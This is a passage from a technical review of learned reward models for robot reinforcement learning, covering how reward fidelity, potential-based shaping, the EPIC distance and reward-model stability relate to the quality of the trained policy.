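People care about more than whether a robot completes its task. Tian and colleagues compared three earlier reward models with the judgements of human evaluators in RoboArena, a benchmark in which people at several sites run robot policies and score each attempt from 0 to 100. They added up each model's rewards over an attempt and measured how often the totals put two attempts in the same order as the human scores. This pairwise accuracy was between 0.72 and 0.77 for picking up and placing objects, in the low or middle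 0.6s for reorienting objects and pouring, and only 0.52 to 0.62 for tool use, such as wiping a whiteboard. Guessing would give 0.50.

These results look worse than those in RRM-Bench-1K, but the two studies compared the models with different references. The benchmark's reference records which conditions of the task hold. The human scores could also reflect grasp stability, unsafe contact or a shortcut, and the differences between attempts could be small. The models in the human comparison were also older (one used GPT-5), so current ones may do better.

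Tian and colleagues blame a shortage of failures in the training data, and they tested this by adding examples of failure to one model's prompt. Written descriptions made little difference, but videos of real failures raised accuracy by about 8% on the simple tasks. On pouring and tool use, the model improved by about 10% when the videos came with a reward for every step. Tian and colleagues had selected those rewards for their agreement with human preferences on the same tasks, so the gain may not carry over to unlabelled tasks.

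### Accuracy within one kind of reward

The most direct evidence that reward fidelity predicts policy quality comes from RoboReward. Lee and colleagues used three tasks from Robomimic, a set of simulated tasks for robot arms. They started with a policy trained on demonstrations and improved it by reinforcement learning. Each attempt received a single reward at the end, from a vision-language model they had trained to grade progress from 1 to 5.

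To vary the accuracy, they saved copies of the reward model at different stages of its training and included the untrained original. They measured each copy's mean absolute error on held-out attempts, then used it to train policies until the policies stopped improving. The correlation between the reward model's accuracy and the policy's performance was 0.83, so a straight line through the points would account for about 69% of the variation in performance.

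This is good evidence for a fairly narrow claim. The copies all came from one model and predicted the same kind of reward, and they differed mostly in how long they had trained. A copy from late in training is probably better in every respect, so the experiment can't show which improvement helped the robot. The error was also measured on the same output the robot trained on, one grade per attempt. RoboReward's failure to detect falls hardly matters here, because the robot never receives a reward for a single step.

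Lee and colleagues also trained three reward models, one to predict success or failure, one to predict progress on a continuous scale, and one to predict progress in five grades. Policies trained with either progress model were nearly as good as those trained on the simulator's own success signal, but policies trained with the learned success model were much worse.

This result complicates the idea of matching the goal, because a success reward is the goal itself and so should be the most faithful reward by definition. The trouble must have come from learning the reward, since the simulator's success signal also consisted of zeros and ones and worked well. One likely reason is that the same mistake causes a larger error in a success label than in a progress grade. If a model misjudges an attempt that nearly succeeded, the progress grade may be off by 1 out of 5, while the success label flips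 from 0 to 1. If so, a learned copy of a less direct measure can be a better guide than a learned copy of the goal.

### Accurate comparisons that did not help the robot

*Event2Reward* (Nie, Fan and colleagues, 2026) reports a case where high accuracy did not lead to a better policy. Its reward model is meant to lower its estimate of progress when a robot moves further from completing the task. People can't easily say how much progress remains after a cup falls back on the table, but they can say that there is less than there was just before. The paper turns such judgements into constraints within a single trajectory, which it calls progress relations. Training penalizes the model if its progress estimate for a frame after the drop isn't lower than for a frame before it.

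The experiment compared several versions of one reward model, which was first trained on time labels from successful attempts. One version received only more time labels. Another also learned to choose between two whole trajectories, one a success and the other a failure at the same task. A third learned progress relations from the same extra trajectories. Each version then helped train a simulated robot on four tasks from the LIBERO-10 benchmark, with five runs per task.

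The robot's reward combined the simulator's success signal with the change in estimated progress:

reward = success signal + γ p(next) − p(now)

The size of the change in p matters. Suppose p is 0.6 just before the cup slips and γ is 0.998. A model whose output tracks elapsed time may rate the next state 0.65, and the robot then receives a reward of about 0.05 for dropping the cup. If the model detects the drop and rates the next state 0.4, the reward is about −0.2.

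The version trained on comparisons chose the successful trajectory in 95.0% of held-out pairs, averaged over ten tasks, and in 98.3% on the four tasks the robot had to learn. But it trained the robot no better than time labels alone did. The learning-curve area (the success rate averaged over all of training) was 19.4% with comparisons, 19.6% with time labels and 36.7% with progress relations.

Nie and colleagues also examined the progress estimates directly, measuring how often the estimate was lower after a permanent setback than before it and how much it varied within a trajectory.

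| Further training | Setbacks scored lower (%) | Range of estimates | Learning-curve area (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time labels | 41.6 | 0.593 | 19.6 |
| Time labels and comparisons | 48.6 | 0.568 | 19.4 |
| Progress relations alone | 58.9 | 0.002 | 8.3 |
| Time labels and progress relations | 54.5 | 0.510 | 36.7 |

The comparison accuracy of 95% describes the network's output for choosing between two trajectories, while the learning-curve area of 19.4% comes from a robot trained on a different output of the same network, which estimates progress. The progress estimates were poor at registering setbacks. The experiment therefore shows that accuracy on one output doesn't guarantee accuracy on another, even when both share nearly all of the network. It doesn't show that an accurate reward trained a bad policy.

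The version trained on progress relations alone is a real example of the tiny reward. It scored setbacks lower more often than the other three versions did, so a measure based only on order would have ranked it first. But the robot trained with it performed worst, because the reward estimates varied by only 0.002 within a trajectory and added almost nothing to the success signal. The version that trained the best robot scored setbacks lower only 54.5% of the time, which is weak fidelity, and that figure comes from just 46 trajectories.

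The two studies are compatible. Lee and colleagues varied the accuracy of one kind of reward and measured the output that the robot used. Nie and colleagues compared kinds of training signal, and their 95% figure was for an output that the robot never used. Together, the studies suggest that fidelity predicts the policy when it is measured on what the robot uses. That means measuring it over whole attempts when the reward comes at the end, and on the direction and size of each change when the reward comes at every step.

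Liang and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from RRM-Bench-1K. Choosing the best of several attempts, or filtering data, needs only a correct order, which the best models already provide. Training on a reward at every step needs much more, because the policy will seek out the states where the reward is wrong. (*CriticHack*, another 2026 paper, found that training against a fixed learned reward can increase successes and errors with the wrong object together.)

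Results from Nie and colleagues on other parts of LIBERO, with ten tasks in each, give a rough test of how far a general ranking of reward models can be trusted. Adding Robometer's reward to the success signal raised the robot's success rate from 47.4% to 60.6% in LIBERO-Object, but lowered it from 66.4% to 56.4% in LIBERO-Goal. Another reward model, Robo-Dopamine, has a lower VOC and a lower tau than Robometer in every version that RRM-Bench-1K covers. The robot trained with Robo-Dopamine succeeded less often than the one trained with Robometer in LIBERO-Object, at 57.6%, but more often in LIBERO-Goal, at 64.0%. Nie and colleagues adapted the two models to the tasks in different ways, so these were not quite the models that the benchmark measured. Still, choosing between them by VOC or tau would have meant using the worse one for LIBERO-Goal, where the success signal alone did better than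 either.

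## Differences that leave the best policy unchanged or make it easier to learn

Correlation and mean absolute error treat every difference from the predefined reward as an error. But some differences cannot change which policy is best, however large they are, and a few make the best policy much easier to find. Others seem negligible but lead to a bad policy. A corridor of five squares can illustrate these cases.

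### Two altered rewards in a corridor

A robot moves along a row of five squares, numbered 0 to 4, going one square forward or back at each step. Square 4 is the goal, and the attempt ends when the robot enters it. The reward is 1 for entering the goal and 0 for every other move. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, the best possible return is 1 from square 3, 0.9 from square 2 and 0.729 from square 0, and the best policy is to go straight to the goal.

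A designer can add reward along the way by attaching a number Φ(s), called a potential, to each state. A move from state s to state s′ then earns an extra

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

If the potential is minus the distance to the goal, it is −4 at square 0 and 0 at square 4. The first step forward then earns 0.9 × (−3) − (−4) = 1.3. A cruder method gives a bonus of 0.2 for every move between squares 2 and 3, in either direction.

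| Move | Original | With the potential | With the bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 0 | 1.3 | 0 |
| 1 to 2 | 0 | 1.2 | 0 |
| 2 to 3 | 0 | 1.1 | 0.2 |
| 3 to 4 | 1 | 2.0 | 1 |
| 1 to 0 | 0 | −0.6 | 0 |
| 2 to 1 | 0 | −0.7 | 0 |
| 3 to 2 | 0 | −0.8 | 0.2 |
| Correlation with the original | 1.00 | 0.57 | 0.97 |

The bonus changes the best policy, even though it correlates almost perfectly with the true reward when the seven moves are weighted equally, as they are here. A robot on square 3 earns 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.2 + … = 2.0 by going back and forth forever to collect the bonus, and 1 by finishing, so the best policy never finishes. The potential leaves the best policy unchanged, despite its poor correlation.

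### Why a potential is harmless

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that this holds for any potential and any task. The core of the argument is a sum in which nearly everything cancels. Over a trajectory of T steps, the extra rewards add up to

(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + … = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀).

Each intermediate potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they cancel, leaving only a term for the first state and a term for the last. The last term shrinks to zero if the trajectory goes on forever, and it is zero if the attempt ends in a state with a potential of 0, as it does in the corridor. The robot cannot affect the first term, because it does not choose where it starts. Every policy's return from a given state therefore shifts by the same amount, and the ranking of the policies stays the same.

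In the corridor, walking straight from square 0 to the goal earns 4.729 with the potential instead of 0.729, and the difference of 4 is −Φ(0). A robot that starts on square 2 earns 2.9 by walking to the goal and 2.0 by moving back and forth between squares 2 and 3 forever. Both figures are 2 higher than under the original reward, so walking to the goal is still better and the potential does not recreate the trap.

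Robot experiments usually stop at a fixed number of steps, so the last term is not quite zero. In Meta-World, with 500 steps and a discount factor of 0.99, this term is less than 1% of the final potential.

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. Apart from multiplying the reward by a positive number, adding a potential is the only change that is safe in every task, since any other can make a worse policy optimal in some task. In a particular task, other changes can also be safe, and *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* extends the theorem to the full set of changes that preserve the optimal policies. In the corridor, for example, a bonus for moving between squares 2 and 3 does no harm if it is below 0.1, because going back and forth is then worth less than finishing. The threshold is 1 − γ, so it drops to 0.01 at a discount factor of 0.99, which means that a small error in a reward can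 do more damage when the robot looks further ahead.

The corridor trap has a well-known precedent, which Klassen (2016) quotes in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of lecture slides on the theorem. In a 1998 experiment, Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding towards a goal but did not penalise it for riding away. The cyclist rode in circles around its starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres. A potential-based reward would have penalised it each time it moved away from the goal.

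### Removing shaping before the comparison

If a learned reward may differ from the predefined one by a potential and a change of scale, a fair comparison has to remove both first. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, devised a distance that does so, the Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC). It first converts each reward function R into a standard form:

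C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[ γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′) ]

The capital letters stand for states and an action drawn at random, and E is the average over the draws. Suppose somebody raises the potential of state s by 1. The reward for leaving s drops by 1, but so does the average reward for leaving s, which the formula subtracts, and the two changes cancel. The term with s′ does the same job for the state the robot enters, and the last term removes any constant. EPIC then takes the Pearson correlation ρ between the two standard forms, which removes the scale, and turns it into a distance between 0 and 1:

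distance = √(1 − ρ) / √2

We can apply EPIC to the corridor by drawing states evenly from the five squares. We set the original reward to 1 for a jump into the goal from any other square and 0 for any other jump, and apply the potential to every jump. The distance from the original is then 0 for the reward with the potential and about 0.17 for the reward with the bonus, so EPIC ranks them correctly, which the plain correlation did not.

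A distance of 0.17 doesn't sound like the difference between reaching the goal and never reaching it. Gleave and colleagues did prove that a small distance limits the damage. Their bound concerns regret, meaning the return a policy gives up compared with the best policy:

regret ≤ 16 K × ‖R‖ × distance / (1 − γ)

Here ‖R‖ measures the typical size of the reward, and K is at least 1 and grows when the comparison gives little weight to moves that the trained policies make often. For the corridor with the bonus, the right-hand side is about 10 even when K is 1, while the largest possible regret is 1. The bound guarantees that regret approaches zero as the distance does, but it guarantees very little at the distances that learned rewards have. The distance also gives no lower bound on regret. If the robot's actions made no difference to what happened next, every policy would earn the same under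 any reward, so regret would be zero at any distance.

The experiments are more encouraging than the bound. Gleave and colleagues used PointMaze, a simulated task in which a point must get around a wall to reach a goal. They learned rewards in four ways, measured each one's distance from the predefined reward, and trained policies on it with nine random seeds. They also hand-wrote a reward called Mirage to defeat the distance measure. Mirage equals the predefined reward everywhere except near one remote spot, where it is higher than at the goal. The distances below differ only in whether the moves used for the comparison came from a random policy, an expert, or a mixture. The last column gives the return under the predefined reward, where higher is better.

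| Reward | Random | Expert | Mixture | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predefined | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | −5.2 |
| Fitted to reward values | 0.036 | 0.034 | 0.026 | −5.5 |
| Fitted to preferences | 0.069 | 0.100 | 0.057 | −5.6 |
| Adversarial, states only | 0.572 | 0.520 | 0.404 | −27.3 |
| Adversarial, states and actions | 0.776 | 0.930 | 0.894 | −30.7 |
| Mirage | 0.017 | 0.000 | 0.397 | −30.4 |

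Among the learned rewards, a small distance was associated with a good policy. The two adversarial rewards came from an algorithm that learns from demonstrations by training a reward and a policy against each other. The policies trained alongside those rewards did about as well as those trained on the predefined reward. New policies trained on the finished rewards failed, presumably because they reached states where the rewards had never been corrected.

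Mirage appears excellent when the data contains only random movements or only expert ones, because neither kind goes near the false goal. A mixture of the two reveals the flaw, because it gets around the wall as an expert would and then wanders at random, which takes it near the false goal. Any test of a reward's outputs, including training a policy and watching it, gives no information about movements that the test doesn't include.

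EPIC is also difficult to use with robots because its standard form pairs states at random, so it evaluates the reward for jumps that no arm could make, such as a gripper moving instantly from one end of the table to the other. The reward network was not trained on such jumps, and *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) points out that evaluating a learned reward outside its training distribution gives inaccurate values. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) attempts to compare rewards when the sample contains few of the possible moves, and still requires a measure to ignore scale, constants and shaping.

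A constant added to the reward can be safely ignored only if attempts do not end early. Adding 0.2 to the reward for every move in the corridor leaves the correlation with the original reward at exactly 1. But wandering forever is then worth 2.0, while finishing from square 3 is worth 1.2, so the robot never finishes. EPIC's proofs assume a task that goes on forever, in which the robot would keep receiving the constant after reaching the goal. This matters a great deal for preference learning, because comparisons between segments of equal length cannot determine the constant. Christiano and colleagues gave all their attempts a fixed length and replaced the early end after a fall with a penalty. They said they did this because the robot can learn something about the task from an early end, but the change also made the constant harmless.

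### How an equivalent reward can be easier to learn

If shaping doesn't change the best policy, its benefit must be that the robot finds that policy faster. Many learning algorithms keep a table of Q-values, which estimate the return that follows each action in each state, and correct the table with experience. Wiewiora showed in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (2003) that a learner that receives shaping rewards makes the same corrections as one that receives none but starts with the potential included in its Q-values. Shaping can therefore give the learner a head start, but a bad potential adds initial errors that it has to correct.

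The best possible head start is the answer itself. Let V*(s) be the return of the best policy from state s, and use it as the potential. The reward for each move becomes the optimal advantage,

A*(s, a) = Q*(s, a) − V*(s),

where Q*(s, a) is the return for taking action a and acting perfectly from then on. The advantage is 0 for the best action and negative for anything worse. In the corridor it is 0 for every forward move and −0.15, −0.17 and −0.19 for stepping back from squares 1, 2 and 3. A robot trained on this reward doesn't need to look ahead at all, since the best action is always the one with the highest immediate reward.

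This reward's correlation with the original is about 0.35, lower than that of either altered reward in the table, and it gives nothing for reaching the goal. Anyone choosing among the corridor rewards by correlation would rank it last, even though it is the easiest to learn from.

V* isn't known before learning, so Ng and colleagues looked for rough estimates of it. In one of their tests, as Klassen describes it, an agent crosses a grid where each move has an 80% chance of working as intended and otherwise goes in a random direction. Each step gives a reward of −1. To estimate the number of steps remaining, they divided the number of squares to the goal by 0.8, and they used the negative of the result as the potential.

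### Teachers who reward progress

People who compare clips may supply something like a potential without being asked, and even scripted labels may have this effect. Christiano and colleagues found that training with 1,400 scripted labels worked slightly better than training with the predefined reward. They suggested, but did not test, that the learned reward was better shaped because the fitting procedure gives positive reward to any behaviour that is typically followed by high reward.

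The mechanism is plausible because each label applies to a whole segment and doesn't identify which step produced the reward. A network trained on too few labels to identify that step will tend to spread the credit over the steps leading up to a success. In another comparison, Christiano and colleagues trained the network to predict each segment's true total reward. These totals provide strictly more information than which of two is larger, but the robots did much worse on the robotics tasks. The researchers attribute this to the scale of the rewards, which varied so widely that the totals were hard to predict.

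Human labellers added advice of their own on Ant, a simulated four-legged robot that has to walk. The instructions asked them to prefer clips in which the robot was standing upright, and robots trained on their labels did significantly better than robots trained on scripted ones. The predefined reward already had a bonus for staying upright, but the hand-written version was less useful. (The human result comes from a single run, against an average of five for the scripted labels, and the comparison is with scripted labels and not with the predefined reward.)

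Enduro, a racing game, is the clearer case of a learned reward working better than the predefined one. The score rises when the player overtakes other cars, which random button presses rarely achieve. The labellers tended to favour any progress towards overtaking, and the agent trained on their preferences outscored one trained with A3C, a standard algorithm, on the game's own score. It did about as well as an agent trained on that score with a different algorithm, DQN. The human labels therefore made up for a weakness in A3C, and an algorithm without that weakness would have had less to gain from them.

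Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward*, offer a more general reason why human preferences might produce well-shaped rewards. They think people compare the quality of the decisions in each segment, whereas the usual model supposes that people compare the rewards collected. In a task with a reward of −1 per step, any two segments of two steps each collect −2, so the usual model predicts that people are equally likely to choose either. But if one segment follows the shortest route and the other leaves the robot 4 points worse off than it could have been, most people would choose the first.

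The regret of a segment is the sum over its steps of V*(s) − Q*(s, a), which is the negative of the sum of the optimal advantages. The probability of preferring segment A to segment B then has the same Bradley-Terry form as before, with advantages in place of rewards. If labels follow this model, an algorithm designed to learn a reward from them will instead learn an approximation of the optimal advantage. Earlier work by the same group found that the regret model predicted a set of human labels better than the usual reward-based model.

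To see whether the mistake helps, Knox and colleagues generated 100,000 error-free preferences from the regret model and learned the approximate advantage from them. They then ran Q-learning, a basic trial-and-error algorithm, in 100 tasks. It learned faster with the approximate advantage as its reward than with the true reward, and faster still with the exact advantage. Both differences were highly significant.

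The test conditions were favorable, with noiseless labels generated by the model being tested, and more of them than any robotics experiment could collect. Knox and colleagues also argue that anyone who has learned the advantage should skip reinforcement learning and take the action with the highest value. If errors in the learned advantage give some loop of states a positive total reward, the policy will circle there and never finish. It will hurry to an ending if every loop has a negative total, even in tasks where it should continue. Treating the advantage as a reward changed performance in 75 of 1,080 runs on 90 small grids, and this rule correctly predicted the direction of the change in 73 of them. Adding artificial steps to the data, in which a finished attempt stays finished and earns 0, reduced the errors but did not eliminate them.

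A scripted teacher adds up rewards, so it follows the usual model by construction and its labels carry no information about advantage. A language model isn't bound by that rule. For example, two attempts at pressing a button might both fail, one with the gripper hovering near the button and the other with the gripper starting far away and moving steadily closer. The scripted teacher will tend to prefer the first, because the predefined reward is higher near the button, while a teacher that judged the decisions would prefer the second. Such cases could account for some of the 28% of labels on which GPT-4o-mini and the scripted teacher disagreed. This is a guess, because Tu and colleagues did not sort the disagreements, but it would be one way for a less faithful reward to train a policy better.

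### Predicting a blurred reward

Shaping makes the policy easier to learn, but changing the reward can also make the reward easier to learn. *DreamSmooth* (Lee, Abbeel and Lee, 2023) showed this for model-based reinforcement learning, in which a robot learns a model of its surroundings, including a network that predicts the reward, and practises largely inside that model. If the network fails to predict a reward, the robot never practises earning it.

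They found that DreamerV3, a leading algorithm of the time, often predicted no reward at all for finishing a task. They suspect the cause is the squared error typically used to train reward models. Suppose a robot pushes a block into a bin and receives a reward of 1 at the moment of contact, which can't be determined exactly from the camera images. A network that predicts the 1 a single step late has a squared error of 1 at the step where it missed the reward and another 1 at the next step, where it predicted a reward that wasn't there. A network that always predicts 0 has a total error of 1 instead of 2, so minimizing squared error favors predicting no reward.

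DreamSmooth spreads each reward over neighbouring steps before the network trains on it, keeping the sum the same, so the robot never receives the exact rewards. If a reward of 1 becomes 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25, predicting it one step late gives a total squared error of 0.25, which is now lower than the 0.375 from predicting no reward.

Smoothing takes one line of code and improved both learning speed and final performance on three simulated jobs: a series of desk-top manipulation tasks, turning a block in a robot hand, and loading rocks into a truck. Each result is based on three random seeds. Smoothing made little difference where rewards were already easy to predict. Showing the network the rare rewards more often also helped, but the robot learned more slowly than with smoothing.

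In Crafter, a two-dimensional survival game, smoothing improved the prediction of rewards for 15 of the 19 achievements that the agents ever reached, but two of the three kinds of smoothing trained worse policies than no smoothing. Those two spread a reward backwards in time as well as forwards, so the network must predict it before the agent has earned it. Lee, Abbeel and Lee suspect that this made the network predict rewards for achievements that never came. The third kind only delays rewards, and it is the only one for which they could prove that the best policy stays the best. On the robot tasks, though, the other two did better.

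### The best reward for a limited learner

All these cases concern learners that fall short of the best policy. *Where Do Rewards Come From?* (Singh, Lewis and Barto, 2009) builds this observation into its definition of the optimal reward function, which depends on the learning agent, a range of environments, and a measure of success called fitness. The optimal reward function is the one that gives the agent the highest expected fitness when it learns from that reward over its lifetime. Under this definition, the reward does not have to resemble the fitness measure.

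In an experiment by Singh and colleagues, an agent lives on a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. Its fitness goes up by 1 for every step on which it isn't hungry. Drinking adds nothing to fitness, but a thirsty agent cannot eat. The researchers tried 3,240 reward functions over lifetimes of 75,000 steps. The best gave −0.05 when the agent was hungry and thirsty and −0.01 when it was only hungry, so it penalised thirst even though thirst isn't part of the fitness measure. Every reward that beat the best fitness-based one had such a penalty. The size of the penalty also mattered, and performance peaked at 0.04. Some rewards favoured quenching thirst so strongly that the agent drank plenty and ate little.

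An agent with perfect foresight would go for water without being rewarded for it, because it would see that eating depends on having water. *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness* (Sorg, Singh and Lewis, 2010) tested this by varying how far ahead an agent could plan. A simulated bird had to find worms at the ends of three corridors, and the designer's reward was 1 per worm. The alternative rewards also rewarded the bird for doing things it had not done recently, which made it explore systematically when no worm was within its planning range.

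At every planning depth, the best alternative reward did at least as well as the designer's own. At some depths, it helped as much as planning two or more steps further ahead. When the bird could plan eight steps ahead, enough to reach a worm from anywhere, no alternative could improve on the designer's reward. With no planning, the bird acted at random, so the reward made no difference.

The effect was very large when the bird could not see the worm until standing on it. The next table gives the average number of worms eaten per 1,000 steps.

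| Agent | Worms per 1,000 steps |
|---|---|
| Acting at random | 6.0 |
| Trained on the designer's reward | 0.009 |
| Trained on the best alternative | 74.5 |
| Able to remember where it has looked | 115.3 |

Training on exactly the right objective produced far worse results than acting at random. The best alternative objective put nearly seven times as much weight on novelty as on eating.

The search for such a reward is called the optimal reward problem, the subject of Sorg's (2011) dissertation, *The Optimal Reward Problem*. In robotics, a policy trained directly on the predefined reward is often used as the upper limit for comparison, which is correct only if the learner finds the best policy. A network trained for 500,000 steps is not such a learner, and it may do better with a reward that suits its weaknesses, much as robots trained on RoboReward's learned progress grades did better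 than those trained on its learned success signal. Different learners can also need different rewards, which fits the finding that changing Meta-World's rewards greatly changed the results of some algorithms and left MAML's unchanged.

The theory gives no reason to expect that a reward learned from preferences will be optimal. Singh et al. and Sorg et al. found optimal rewards by searching through many candidates and measuring each against the real objective, and fitting a network to labels involves no such search. If the learned reward suits the learner, either the experimenters were lucky or the teachers put useful advice into their labels, as they did on Ant.

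### What shaping cannot excuse

To check whether shaping explains a mismatch between a learned reward and the predefined one, we can compare pairs of routes with the same start, end and number of steps. Shaping adds an amount to the return that depends only on those three things. If shaping is the only difference, the gap in return between the two routes must therefore be the same under both rewards, apart from a scale factor common to all pairs.

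In the corridor, the robot can leave square 2 and return to it in two steps, through either square 1 or square 3. Both trips are worth 0 under the original reward and 0.38 with the potential. With the bonus, the trip through square 1 is worth 0 and the trip through square 3 is worth 0.38. Because the bonus changes the value of only one trip, it can't be shaping, and it adds reward exactly where the robot gets stuck. The two button-pressing attempts that Tu and colleagues plotted can't be compared this way, because the button ends up pressed in one and released in the other. Nobody seems to have run this check on their reward network.

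Most learned rewards would not strictly meet the condition for potential-based shaping, but in Meta-World this often does no harm because attempts don't end when the robot succeeds. If the reward is highest when the task is done, the robot does best by finishing the task and staying there, even if it also receives reward for being close to the goal along the way, which potential-based shaping would not give. If the task ended at success, the same reward would encourage the robot to hover just short of the goal.

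Helpful shaping cannot make up for a reward that is highest in the wrong place. The false goal in Mirage covered a small, rarely visited area, but it still made the policy fail. Shaping also cannot fix a flawed predefined reward, because it preserves whichever policy that reward makes best. If the predefined reward is higher for holding the gripper beside the button than for pressing it, a robot trained on a perfectly shaped copy will still learn to hold its gripper there, only sooner.

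## Whether a steadier reward model matters more than an accurate one

A predefined reward stays fixed throughout training, but in the online loop the learned reward changes whenever new labels arrive. One of Tu and colleagues' guesses about RL-SaLLM-F was that imagined trajectories made its reward model's training more stable, and that this mattered more than the mismatch with the predefined reward. Other experiments suggest that steadiness does help when labels are scarce, but accounts for only part of a good reward's advantage.

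### How one refit disturbs the robot's training

SAC's critic learns by moving its estimate for each stored step towards a target. Leaving out the bonus for variety, the target is

target = r̂(s, a) + γ Q(s′, a′),

where r̂ is the learned reward and Q(s′, a′) is the critic's own estimate of the return from the next step onwards.

Suppose an arm hovers beside the button and receives a reward of 0.50 per step. With γ at 0.99, hovering forever is worth 0.50 / 0.01 = 50. The teacher then labels some new pairs, and the refitted network lowers the reward for hovering to 0.45, which makes the correct value 45. PEBBLE immediately recomputes every reward in the buffer, but the critic still values the next state at 50, so its new target is 0.45 + 0.99 × 50 = 49.95. Even if the critic moved all the way to its target at each update, it would need 69 updates to fall to 47.5, halfway to the correct value.

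In the meantime, the critic's estimates mix the old reward with the new one, and they catch up sooner in states that the algorithm replays often. The critic can therefore rank two actions wrongly even if both versions of the reward rank them correctly. The actor follows that ranking, so the robot visits different states, and the teacher's next pairs come from those states. The new labels lead to another refit of the reward model, possibly before the critic has caught up with the last one.

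Some of this movement is useful. If the reward for hovering is too high, the robot will hover, the teacher will prefer segments in which the button goes down, and the next refit will correct the mistake. Other movement corrects nothing, because comparisons between segments of equal length don't determine the reward's offset. A refit can add 0.05 to the reward at every step without changing how well it fits the labels, and every correct value then rises by 5. *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* describes a simple precaution, which is to rescale the learned reward to a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one, using a running average. This gives the critic a steadier objective without changing the best policy.

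The same problem arises outside preference learning. *Dual-Force* (2025) trains varied skills from recorded data, using a reward that changes at every iteration. According to the paper, repeatedly fitting a value function to such a target, often with one small update per iteration, can make the procedure collapse. To address this, the method gives the value function a compact description of the current reward as an extra input, so the network can treat each version of the reward as a separate task instead of overwriting what it learned about the last one.

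Keeping the reward model fixed can also harm training. *EvoHIL* (2026) studies robots that learn with a person's help and get their reward from a camera-based model of success. If the scene's appearance changes, a fixed model starts to give wrong rewards, which corrupt the critic's targets. *EvoHIL* therefore keeps updating the reward model, and replays old recordings with altered lighting to limit how much performance degrades under the original conditions.

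### Three kinds of stability

"Stability" can describe a reward model, a set of repeated training runs or a single policy. A reward model is stable across refits if it gives a stored step about the same reward after each update. Training is stable across seeds if runs that differ only in their random numbers end with similar results. A policy has a stable learning curve if it keeps what it has learned, instead of, for example, succeeding after 300,000 steps and failing after 400,000.

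A reward model can be steady across refits and still be useless. For example, a network that gives every state the same reward doesn't change between refits, but a robot can learn nothing from it.

The other two are easy to confuse because papers usually plot an average over seeds. *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2024) reports that robots trained with PEBBLE opened a door in 79.6% of attempts, with a standard deviation of 39.8 percentage points over the final evaluations of five runs. Four runs at 99.5% and one at zero would produce exactly these figures. If that happened, four policies almost always opened the door and one never did, but a reader who saw only the average could think that all five usually worked. Averaging can also hide instability within runs, since five policies that lose and regain a skill at different times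 may produce a fairly smooth curve.

### Steadier rewards from fewer labels

*Sample-Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics Aware Rewards* (Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues, 2023) provides the best direct evidence on stability across refits. Its method, REED (Rewards Encoding Environment Dynamics), trains the reward network to learn both the dynamics of the robot's environment and the teacher's preferences.

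An ordinary reward network learns only from labelled segments, which are a tiny fraction of the robot's experience. REED adds a training task that needs no labels, so it can use every step in the buffer. An encoder within the network turns a state and an action into a list of numbers, and a small second network uses that list to predict the encoding of the next state. The reward is a weighted sum of the numbers in the list, so less has to be learned from the labels. Metcalf and colleagues expected the reward to generalise better between actions with similar outcomes, and to change less from one refit to the next.

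They tested two versions. The predicted encoding has to point in the same direction as the real one in the distillation version, and has to pick out the real next state from a set of candidates in the contrastive version. The table compares both with PEBBLE on three simulated walking and running tasks, using an error-free scripted teacher. The scores are returns under the predefined reward, as a fraction of SAC's return when trained directly on that reward. Each score is averaged over all of training, so faster learning also raises it.

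| Task | PEBBLE, 500 labels | PEBBLE, 50 labels | REED distillation, 50 labels | REED contrastive, 50 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker-walk | 0.74 | 0.21 | 0.66 | 0.62 |
| Quadruped-walk | 0.56 | 0.38 | 0.65 | 0.31 or 0.83 |
| Cheetah-run | 0.86 | 0.35 | 0.63 | 0.70 |

(The paper gives 0.31 in its main table and 0.83 in its appendix for the contrastive version on quadruped-walk. The abstract uses the higher figure.)

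The abstract also claims that 50 labels achieve the same performance as existing approaches with 500. These figures support that only for quadruped-walk. On the other two tasks, REED with 50 labels did much better than PEBBLE with 50 and came fairly close to PEBBLE with 500.

The gains were smaller on Meta-World, where one observation looks much like the next. On Button Press, the contrastive version raised the score from 0.37 to 0.49 with 2,500 labels and made no difference with 10,000. The distillation version collapsed on the Meta-World tasks when it received coordinates instead of images, because its encoder gave every state the same encoding. That makes the next encoding trivial to predict, but any reward computed from it is the same whether or not the button is pressed.

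To measure steadiness, Metcalf and colleagues computed how much the predicted reward for each step in the buffer varied across refits. They compared PEBBLE with the distillation version of REED on walker-walk and quadruped-walk. REED's rewards varied less when there were few labels. With 500 or more labels, the two methods' rewards varied by about the same amount.

If steadiness were the whole explanation, REED's advantage should have disappeared at that point. Metcalf and colleagues describe the two methods as performing more similarly with more labels, and on cheetah-run they did. But on quadruped-walk with 500 labels, the distillation version of REED scored 1.10 and PEBBLE scored 0.56, a difference too large for steadiness alone to explain.

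In a follow-up test, Metcalf and colleagues froze each finished reward function and used it to train a new SAC policy from scratch. With the rewards frozen, neither method could benefit from being steadier across refits. REED's rewards still trained better policies than PEBBLE's, which suggests that the quality of the reward contributed to the improvement. The researchers conclude that stability only "partially" explains it.

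The frozen rewards also give a rough idea of how much a changing reward harms the policy. On quadruped-walk with more than 200 labels, policies trained on REED's frozen reward did better than those trained while the reward was still changing. They also learned faster than policies trained on the predefined reward, which surprised the researchers. But the new policies had another advantage besides a fixed reward, because their reward reflected all the labels from the first step, while the original policies began with a reward fitted to very few. On walker-walk, the new policies usually did slightly worse than the originals, which Metcalf and colleagues took as a sign that both kinds of reward had overfitted to the steps they were trained on.

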